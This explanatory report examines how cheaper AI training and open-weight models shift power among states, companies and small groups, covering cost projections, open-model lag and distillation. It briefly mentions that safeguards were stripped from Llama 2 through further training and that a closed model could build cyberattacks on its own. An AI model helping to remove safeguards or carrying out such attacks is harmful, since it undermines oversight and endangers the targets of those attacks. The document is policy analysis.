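# Cheap AI and the Balance of Power Between States and Non-State Actors

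## What did Paul Scharre's 2024 report say about the cost and spread of AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models become cheaper to reproduce over time. Only a handful of companies can afford to build a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but within a few years many more organisations can afford to build its equal. If that pattern holds, abilities that only a few firms have at first will eventually be available to almost anyone. Some of these abilities matter to national security, such as finding flaws in software or helping with laboratory biology. It is an open question whether their spread moves power from states to non-state actors.

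A non-state actor is anyone other than a government, including lone hackers, armed groups, and companies such as Google and OpenAI. Cheap AI could help small groups a great deal and the largest firms only a little, or the reverse, so its effect on the balance of power with states may differ between them.

Developers train a model by running text or other data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its predictions improve. This takes computation, or compute, which engineers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The developer can then keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish them. Anyone can download, run and modify a published, "open-weight" model without paying for its training.

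Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tried to estimate when AI would spread and what it would cost. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre (2024) extrapolated the trends of the time, starting from OpenAI's GPT-4, whose final training run took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations and cost about $50 million.

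### The arithmetic of falling costs

The projection combines two trends. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every 8.4 months, and better chips double the compute a dollar buys every 2.1 years, or 25.2 months. Together, they halve the cost of matching a given model about every 6.3 months (1/8.4 + 1/25.2 = 1/6.3). Over five years, that makes about nine and a half halvings, which cut the cost roughly 700-fold. Scharre rounds this to 1,000.

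In Scharre's main example, a frontier model of 2026 costs $1.5 billion to train. Matching it costs $30 million by 2029 and $2 million by 2031. The projected cost of matching GPT-4 falls from $50 million in 2022 to $250,000 in 2026. These figures cover only the final training run. They exclude the cost of failed experiments and of engineers who know how to keep thousands of chips working together. Scharre thinks some actors will find these engineers harder to get than money.

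Most of the fall in cost comes from the 8.4-month halving time, which is based on work by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Their 2024 paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Scharre used their unpublished results, which had an interval of 5.3 to 13 months. Because the halvings compound, that interval allows anything from a 130-fold to a 13,000-fold fall in cost over five years.

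Most later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models that took different tests on a single scale, gives rates higher than the older ones but broadly consistent with them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, gives a far higher figure. It estimates that the compute needed to match a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, against about threefold in Ho and colleagues' data. A commenter on the forum version objected that a few wasteful models, such as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3, produce most of that result, because their developers had used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. This is a fair point about the best available methods, but it matters less for the spread of AI, since a follower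 only has to match the model that exists, and a wasteful model takes relatively little compute to match.

Several estimates have costs halving every six to eight months, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that their agreement is a coincidence, because some measure the cost of training a model and others the cost of running a finished one. Costs are clearly falling, but the exact rate is uncertain. If anything, the rate Scharre chose now looks slow.

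### Few builders, many followers

Training frontier models is getting more expensive, even though imitating them is getting cheaper. When Scharre wrote, the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every seven months. Chips were improving much more slowly, so the cost was doubling about every ten months. If that trend continued, a frontier run would cost $3.6 billion in 2027 and $50 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure exceeds the tens of billions a year that Scharre thinks a large company could spend. If spending growth tapers off, the cost still reaches $4.3 billion in 2030. Either way, only a few developers could afford to train frontier models, and in the extreme case only the United States, China and the European Union could.

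Scharre thus expects fewer and fewer organisations to build the best models, while the kind of models they built a few years earlier spread widely. Models can spread once a single actor who is willing to publish the weights can afford to train one, because others can then use it without training their own. The first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, an open release, cost only $600,000 to train. By Scharre's count, an open equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared after 14 months, and one of GPT-3.5 after seven.

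The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Scharre models the harshest case, in which a developer gets no hardware improvement after 2020 but can buy as many old chips as it likes and still learns of new algorithms. A frontier model would cost this developer nearly four times the normal price in 2024 and ten times in 2027. Better algorithms then make any given model affordable, and Scharre estimates the resulting delay at two to three years.

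One of the calculations behind this doesn't match its stated rate. Scharre says algorithmic progress alone would cut a chip-denied developer's price for matching a 2026 frontier model from $10 billion to about $50 million in four years. If the price halves every 8.4 months, it falls about 52-fold in four years, to roughly $190 million, and takes about 5.3 years to reach $50 million. A fall to $50 million in four years is 200-fold, which matches the 6.3-month halving time for algorithms and hardware combined. Scharre seems to have included the hardware gains that this developer is supposed to go without. The 2028 example, in which the price falls from $120 billion to $600 million, has the same problem.

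The estimated delay still holds, as long as "delay" means the time until a developer denied chips can match a model for what the model's first developer paid. The table applies the 8.4-month rate to Scharre's prices.

| Year of frontier model | Price on new chips | Price on old chips | Wait until the old-chip price falls to the original price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $280 million | $1 billion | 1.3 years |
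| 2026 | $1.5 billion | $10 billion | 1.9 years |
| 2028 | $10 billion | $120 billion | 2.5 years |

Algorithms improve as much in 8.4 months as chips do in 25.2, a third of the time, so each year of chip progress that an actor misses delays it by about four months. Missing the six years from 2020 to 2026 therefore delays it by two years. The error matters more for an actor that can spend tens of millions of dollars but not billions. That actor waits more than a year longer than Scharre's example implies, so chip controls, if they work at all, hold back poorer actors for longer than the report suggests.

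### A fixed threshold that changes its meaning

Scharre also projected that a rule based on a fixed amount of compute would become less effective as chips and algorithms improve. In October 2023, the Biden administration issued an executive order that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, about five times GPT-4's estimated total. Better chips would cut the price of a run that size from $155 million in 2024 to $30 million in 2029, still too much for most actors. Better algorithms would let a developer stay under the threshold and still match what a 10^26-operation run achieved in 2024, for about $10 million in 2026 and less than $1 million in 2028.

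Regulators would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold to catch a fixed level of danger, or keep raising it to catch only the frontier. Scharre sees some use in leaving it unchanged, because a fixed threshold may slow the spread of abilities much greater than the ones it first caught. If frontier models reach 10^28 operations by the late 2020s, algorithms will have to improve for about another five years before a 10^26-operation run can match those models.

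That reasoning assumed that frontier developers would stay well above the line. Scharre projected, as his central estimate, that they would pass 10^27 operations in 2026. But Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, later reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26. That count includes the later stages of training, as the forum user backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Some of those models advanced the frontier, and a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them.

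Scharre concluded that limits on compute slow the spread of AI but do not stop it. He therefore advised pairing controls on chips with controls on trained models, such as export restrictions on the most capable ones. Without controls on models, a Chinese laboratory that cannot buy the chips to train a model can download one instead.

### What Scharre does not argue

Scharre's report is mostly about companies, academic laboratories and China. It discusses malign users briefly, mostly in a passage on how easily people can strip the safeguards from an open model (19 hours of further training produced an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 2). In announcing the report, CNAS (2024) focused on chips and competition with China. Other writers do cite small groups as a reason for controls. Barnett (2025) says one aim a government might have in controlling compute is to keep dual-use AI (AI with both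 civilian and harmful uses) from malicious non-state actors.

The conclusion that states will lose power to such groups requires at least two premises that Scharre does not supply. The first is that small groups can turn a model into usable power. The second is that they gain more from the same falling costs than states and large firms do.

### Why leaders can stay ahead while capabilities spread

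A simple model bears on who gains from falling costs. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the performance of an AI model as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h turns that money into compute, and its value rises as chips improve. The function f_a turns compute into performance p, a measured quantity such as the model's error on test data, and its value rises as algorithms improve. More money always buys more performance, and the same money buys more next year than this year because chips and algorithms improve over time.

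The formula implies two effects. The spending needed to reach a given level of performance falls, which is the access effect that Scharre's price projections describe. The performance a developer can get for a given amount of spending also rises, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. This second effect reaches every developer, including the richest. If a leader spends more than a follower and both use the same chips and algorithms, the leader has the better model at every date, however cheap training becomes.

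The paper illustrates this with a large investor, a middling company and an individual, who all want "Capability X". The large investor gets it first, the company later and the individual last. By the time the individual has it, the large investor has something better.

At Scharre's rates, if everyone's budget stays constant, a follower who spends a tenth of the leader's budget would match the leader's present model after about 21 months. At a hundredth of the budget, it would take about three and a half years, and at a thousandth, a little over five. By then the leader's effective compute (training compute adjusted upward for better algorithms) would have grown by the same factor of ten, a hundred or a thousand, so the gap would be as wide as before. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between a leader's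 discovery of a capability and its wide reproduction the "critical period", in which governments can prepare defences.

Leads do shrink where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader is now worth almost nothing. Once leaders reach such a ceiling, the performance effect stops helping them, while the access effect keeps bringing others up to their level. The ceiling can also be practical. For example, a voice-controlled device that accepts only a fixed list of commands works no better if it understands rare words. This part of the model is the most favourable to small groups, because someone who needs only a certain level of skill is unaffected by how far the frontier has moved, unless the leaders use their better AI to block the attempt.

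Other factors preserve or widen a lead. Leading developers keep increasing their budgets. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023, an increase few others could match. Rising budgets widen the lead, but they don't delay the date when others can match today's model. Leading developers also keep their methods secret. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about either for GPT-4. Some developers design their own chips. In winner-takes-all markets, a firm can stay dominant after losing its technical advantage because it has built the model into products customers already use, or because its size lets it undercut competitors. Where rivals compete head to head, as in financial trading, a slight performance advantage can win most of the reward.

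Algorithmic progress may have helped large AI developers more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of a range of sizes, using both the transformer design and the older LSTM design it replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one that took more compute. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales. Their experiments stopped at models of about 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the results for large models are extrapolations. If they hold, a small group that trains its own model from scratch will find its costs falling more slowly than Scharre's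 8.4 months suggests.

A group that downloads someone else's model weights avoids most of this. It pays nothing for training, needs no secret methods and gets the full benefit of algorithms that work best at large scale. It has to wait until a developer with a large budget decides to publish the weights, but the developer cannot take them back afterward.

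## How fast have AI capabilities spread since then, and who supplies them?

Groups that rely on downloaded models get new abilities only after an open-weight model matches the capability that a closed model reached first. Most recent estimates put this lag at between three and eight months.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

To measure the lag, researchers score open and closed models on the same benchmarks, or standard tests, and find how long ago a closed model first matched today's best open model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a similar index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in five fields, partly with unpublished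 questions. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a model from another Chinese company. Two other studies cover only cyberattack skills: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI's Barry.

| Source | Period or date | Skills tested | Lag |
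|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General, some tests private | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General, some tests private | 6 months (4 on cyber) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 in 2025) |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 months |

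The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement, because developers can tune a model to tests with public questions. V4 Pro was level with closed models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a public science test, compared with 91 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On a software test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, it scored 44 percent, compared with 60 percent for Opus. Epoch AI accepts that its own figures may be too low because of such tuning.

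Analysts also differ on when an open model counts as having caught up. For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI resampled the test results many times and treated an open model as level if it won at least 5 percent of the comparisons. If Epoch AI had required the open model to score higher, the lag would have been six months.

The measured lag also depends on the date, because it grows every day until a new release cuts it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best open-weight model in December 2026. By Raschka's count, its lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days by 3 December. In 2024 the gap closed for a while, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model on Epoch AI's index.

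A model can also be slightly behind overall but much further behind in one skill. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights came out in July 2026, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest closed models at cyberattacks. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short cyber exercises but nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. The cyber tests and the private benchmarks are probably better guides to danger, and they show a lag of four to eight months.

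Open models can stay the same number of months behind closed models while the difference in ability grows. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. It puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

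### Why the lag is shorter than Scharre projected

Scharre estimated that a developer denied new chips would be delayed by two to three years. Chinese companies, which make most of the leading open-weight models, are only months behind. The estimate assumed that the controls worked perfectly, so this shorter gap doesn't refute it. In practice, DeepSeek trained its best-known models on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip that was slowed down to comply with US rules and could be sold legally in China until October 2023.

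Algorithms have also improved faster than Scharre assumed. His halving time of 8.4 months implies a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated about sixfold. At the sixfold rate, and with Scharre's rate of chip improvement, the cost of matching a given model falls about 40,000-fold in five years instead of 700-fold. A developer limited to old chips would wait just over a year, instead of 1.9 years, to match a 2026 frontier model at its original cost.

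The final training run for a frontier model turned out to cost less than the $1.5 billion Scharre expected for 2026. Most of that year's Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations, and at Scharre's prices a run of that size would cost about $80 million, which many companies could pay. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, but still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Finding out what to train may cost more than the final run, and a follower can avoid part of that expense.

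### What DeepSeek's models cost

DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. It made R1 by training V3 further into a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. Many people took this as the price of catching up with American companies.

The figure is 2.788 million hours of chip time multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covers V3's final training run, or about 2,000 chips running for two months. It leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, salaries, the price of the chips if DeepSeek bought them, and the later training that produced R1. These omitted costs are large. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), use much more compute for experiments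 than for final runs.

Some commentators doubted that DeepSeek had used so little chip time (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, 2025), but the number is plausible. Epoch AI estimates V3's training compute at 3.4 × 10^24 operations. Over the reported chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision, which is normal for a large training run. This only shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, since the compute estimate also relies on what DeepSeek disclosed about the model.

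DeepSeek's V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used about a sixth as much training compute. At Scharre's rate of algorithmic progress, matching GPT-4 would by then have taken about that much compute, but V3 scored higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, 133 to 126. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Its estimate for o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 imitated, is 4 × 10^25, but that figure is speculative.

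Meta had needed 30.84 million hours on faster chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about the same as DeepSeek's V3 or worse. Part of DeepSeek's saving came from a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the network processes each piece of text. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that this design alone saves about sevenfold, but mainly in training runs above 10^23 operations. DeepSeek was efficient, but it had thousands of advanced chips, and a small group could not have done the same.

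### Distillation, copied methods and chips

Followers can also learn from a leader's finished model through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. DeepSeek did this with its own R1, using about 800,000 examples to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The 32-billion-parameter version kept most of R1's performance on a mathematics competition test, scoring 72.6 percent to R1's 79.8 percent, but the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 28.9 percent.

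Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's outputs, a technique called distillation. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, which might amount to 100 billion tokens (word fragments), about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to train smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer match broad frontier abilities with several times less compute, and that a developer who wants only a narrow skill can save far more compute. But distillation can't replace the trial-and-error training that good reasoning models need, and it works only on models that outsiders can query.

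On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters (2026) in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competitors. An unnamed US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was one of several factors.

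Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, just below the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi used about one-eleventh as much training compute. If general algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed sixfold a year, it would account for a factor of about 2.3 in that time, leaving a nearly fivefold difference. Distillation could explain all of the remaining difference, as could some mix of distillation, copied methods and tuning to public benchmarks. This calculation is rough, because the compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

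Methods are easier to copy once a leader has shown that they work. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, yet several other companies had their own reasoning models within months. In seven months, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The team had only an outline of the system's design and perhaps half the compute, and its version scored about 80 on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.

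Developers don't always need a large dataset of their own either. Chahal, Toner and Rahkovsky (2021), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argued in *Small Data's Big AI Potential* that several methods work with little data. One is transfer learning, in which a developer takes a model trained on a large dataset and adapts it with a small one. Open weights make transfer learning much easier, because the publisher has already paid for the large dataset.

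Chinese developers also get advanced chips despite the export controls, and Epoch AI names smuggling and renting through foreign cloud services as ways they do so. These routes ease the shortage but don't end it. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was always the ban on advanced chips, not money.

### The companies that publish their weights

Wealthy companies supply the strong open-weight models, and most of these companies are now Chinese. Meta and the French company Mistral made six of the eight key open-weight releases that *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists for 2023 and 2024. Nine of the ten it lists from January 2025 to August 2026 are Chinese, and the exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss. The best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier by Raschka's count, twice as far behind as the Chinese model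 Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but investors valued it at $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and at $65 billion by July, according to CAISI. It can raise more money than any armed group or academic laboratory could.

These companies have commercial reasons to give their models away. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, which spreads it further than Moonshot could alone.

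Such reasons can change. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg called open-source AI "the path forward", but by 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next major model closed and release open versions eventually. Baidu moved the other way and opened its models after R1's success. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all stopped publishing, the lag would grow quickly.

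### What it costs to run a downloaded model

Running a large model costs money even when downloading it is free. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 data-centre chips, which in practice means using three eight-chip servers. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, those servers would cost about $50 an hour, or $420,000 for a year of constant use, and newer chips generally cost more. Storing the parameters at lower precision can halve the hardware needed, but it sometimes reduces quality.

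A company or a well-organised criminal group could afford this, but most users don't need their own hardware because cloud companies rent out access to open models by the token. At developers' advertised prices, AISI found that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek got less far. The best open models are not always cheaper than closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026). A hosting company can also monitor its customers and cut them off, so someone with something to hide may still want private hardware.

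Smaller models run on much cheaper machines. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's benchmark performance within a year or less. Small models tend to store fewer facts than large ones with similar scores, so their scores may overstate their usefulness. Still, a person with a good gaming computer can run a model at home that scores roughly as well as last year's best, without anyone monitoring its use.

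### Can the leaders stay ahead?

Followers have caught up with old frontier models but have not overtaken the new ones, as the performance effect would predict. On Epoch AI's cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October 2026, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By then the best closed models had reached 171, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, who warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

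In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI considers three ways a poorer developer could make up a tenfold gap: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and training on the leaders' outputs. Each closes the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one.

Invention probably favors the leading developers. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and the leaders can run more experiments and pay more for talent. Many of the best ideas also work better at scale. When Sanderson and colleagues trained small language models, some improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5 even at that size, while others made the small models worse and helped only as the models grew. They conclude that limits on hardware slow progress but cannot stop all of it.

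Copying helps both sides, since leaders read followers' papers and can inspect their open models. Even a follower that learned a leader's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving during that time. Distillation favours followers, but Epoch AI doubts that the advantage is as much as a factor of ten. It concludes that poorer developers probably can't compete at the frontier, but admits that the evidence is thin.

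The compute gap may widen. About 72 percent of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Leading companies can also use their own models to speed up their research, and companies with more compute can run more models.

Leading companies also hold some models back. Most comparisons use publicly available models, so these companies' true lead is longer than the measured lag. Holding models back also keeps followers from distilling them. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, only to selected defenders. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that within five months Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, which had strong abilities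 of the same kind.

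## Who gains power as AI spreads: small groups, large firms or states?

Criminals, companies and governments can all get cheap models, but writers disagree about who will gain most from them. They agree that costs are falling but not on what will stay scarce. Some expect small groups to gain because they think a lack of capability was the main thing holding such groups back. Others expect large firms to gain because they think computing power and digital infrastructure will stay in few hands. Those who expect states to gain point to money, organisation and legal authority, which a downloaded model doesn't supply.

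### The case for small groups

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later ran Microsoft AI, made the best-known argument that power will spread to individuals. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that almost every important technology, from the plough to the telephone, became cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely. They expect AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) to do the same. In the past, only governments and the rich could build the most powerful technologies, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, but Suleyman expects AI to be available to everyone, including "a lone wolf with an ax to grind" (*How the AI revolution will reshape the world*, 2023).

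Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that a "grand bargain" holds a state together, in which citizens let the state monopolise force and expect order and public services in return. Cyberattacks, engineered diseases, disinformation and job losses would make it harder for states to provide these, and many states are already fragile. Suleyman and Bhaskar use "containment" for the ability to monitor, restrict and if necessary shut down a technology. Without it, they expect either an eventual catastrophe or a surveillance state that prevents one by watching everybody.

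Suleyman expects small groups to gain power, but he also expects AI to create giant businesses and to strengthen some states while weakening others. Gardels's *Containing AI In Open Societies* quotes Suleyman's observation that social media "created a few giants and a million tribes". On this view, the losers are ordinary governments, which have to deal with both.

The economist Samuel Hammond describes a slower process in his essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation. He asks readers to imagine that everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could accept the loss of privacy, line their walls with lead, or ban the glasses and have the state inspect everyone's eyewear. A few voyeurs would be enough to force this choice, much as the 19 hijackers of September 11 changed airport security for every traveller.

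In the second part of the Foundation for American Innovation series, Hammond expects liberal governments to respond badly and to weaken relative to the rest of society. Private organisations adopt AI faster than the state does, and constitutional rights limit what the state may do with it. If AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector, for example, the US government could not force a suspect to take the test, but an employer could secretly run it on a recording of someone's face.

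The third part of the Foundation for American Innovation series projects this forward to the 2040s, assuming the US government barely adapts. In this scenario, income shifts from labour to capital, and tax revenue falls. AI-assisted lawsuits overload the courts, so businesses turn to private arbitration. People who can afford private security and schooling buy them. Hammond cites ride-hailing as a small-scale precedent. It cut taxis' share of trips in New York from about 90 percent to 10 percent in five years and moved much of the market's regulation from a public commission to private platforms.

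In Hammond's account, the state loses power mainly to companies, gated neighbourhoods and privately run cities, and militias and drug cartels play only a minor part. His argument therefore supports the claim that power will shift away from the state much more than the claim that it will shift to terrorists or lone hackers. He also allows that the state could become more powerful instead. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns of both an "absent Leviathan", which loses its legitimacy to private actors with advanced AI, and a "despotic" one, which uses AI to watch and control its citizens.

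### The case for large firms

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that the world was becoming "technopolar", with a few technology companies rivalling states for influence. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, he reasons that these companies own and write the rules for the digital infrastructure on which people increasingly work, trade and argue, and on which governments depend. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network the rioters had used, all without a government order.

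Bremmer (2025), in *The Technopolar Paradox*, adds AI to this argument, arguing that only the few firms that can build advanced models know most of what those models can do. His main example of corporate power is SpaceX's Starlink satellite service, which kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion of 2022. Elon Musk later refused to extend the service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships, even when the Pentagon asked.

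In 2021 Bremmer described three possible futures, in which technology companies would become independent of governments, be brought under government control, or replace governments. By 2025 he thought none of these had happened. In China the state had taken full control of its technology firms. In the United States the firms were gaining influence over the state, partly because AI and other new technologies needed government support to grow. Musk spent nearly $300 million on the 2024 elections and then received sweeping authority over federal agencies. Bremmer warned that the alliance between Trump and the technology industry might not last, and within weeks Musk had left the government and quarrelled publicly with Trump.

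Bremmer himself raises the main objection to the thesis, which is that companies are subject to national law and their servers, staff and money sit on some state's territory. China shows that a determined government can use this to control them. Bradford (2026), in *How Technology Is Reshaping the World Order*, notes that technology firms pursue their own agendas but have also become central assets for governments. *Digital Disintegration* describes states trying to control the supply of AI by forming blocs with chosen firms and allies.

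Open-weight models weaken the power of firms that sell AI, because a firm can't keep charging for an ability that anyone can download a few months later. But data centre owners can still refuse to run a downloaded model for a customer, just as Amazon refused to host the social network Parler.

### The case for states

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that inventing a technology matters less than reorganising to use it. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he gives the example of the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918 but thought of its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used it as a floating airfield, and their approach transformed naval warfare.

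Horowitz's adoption capacity theory holds that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change. Expensive methods favour rich states, while those that require major reorganisation favour organisations that can overrule their elites, such as fighter pilots who don't want drones. Cheap technology with a large civilian market spreads quickly, which shortens the inventor's lead. In 2018 Horowitz left open whether military AI would spread this way or would depend on costly, specialised research that only the leading powers could do. In a later article, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz leans towards the first answer and expects only limited first-mover advantages in most uses of AI.

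So the theory favours actors with both money and organisation. Most of these are states, though not necessarily the leading ones. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of Horowitz's book, applies the theory to any "state or actor". The book treats suicide bombing as a military innovation. It cost very little, but many long-established armed groups did not adopt it, because it would have disrupted how they worked.

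Events since then give some support to both halves of the theory. Carnegie Endowment (2026) used autonomous drones as a case study of the barriers that slow the US military's adoption of AI, and concluded that physical autonomous systems may be harder to spread through the force than software for analysing intelligence. Cheap guided weapons have meanwhile reached weaker powers, a trend Horowitz calls "precise mass". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he points to Ukraine, the Red Sea and the fighting between Israel and Iran. Scharre (2026) similarly concludes from the American war with Iran that cheap drones and AI let smaller states and non-state actors "punch above their weight".

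Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a much larger role for the state. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that AI would match human AI researchers by about 2027. Vast numbers of copies would then automate AI research and make a decade of progress in a year or less, giving whoever controlled them a decisive military advantage. He thought start-ups could not protect such a technology from Chinese spies and Washington would not leave it in private hands, so he expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. This did not have to mean outright nationalisation, in his view, as the laboratories might become something like defence contractors.

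That deadline has not passed, but by late 2026 the leading American laboratories were still private companies competing with one another. The Pentagon had also fallen out with Anthropic, partly over autonomous weapons, according to CNAS (2026). The US government then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which effectively barred it from government work.

The dispute fits none of the three predictions neatly. A private company resisted the military over the use of its models, which is roughly what Bremmer would expect. The government then punished the company, using a power no company has over a government. But it did so by giving up some of the best models available, whereas Aschenbrenner expected it to take control of them.

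### Do models help novices with biological weapons?

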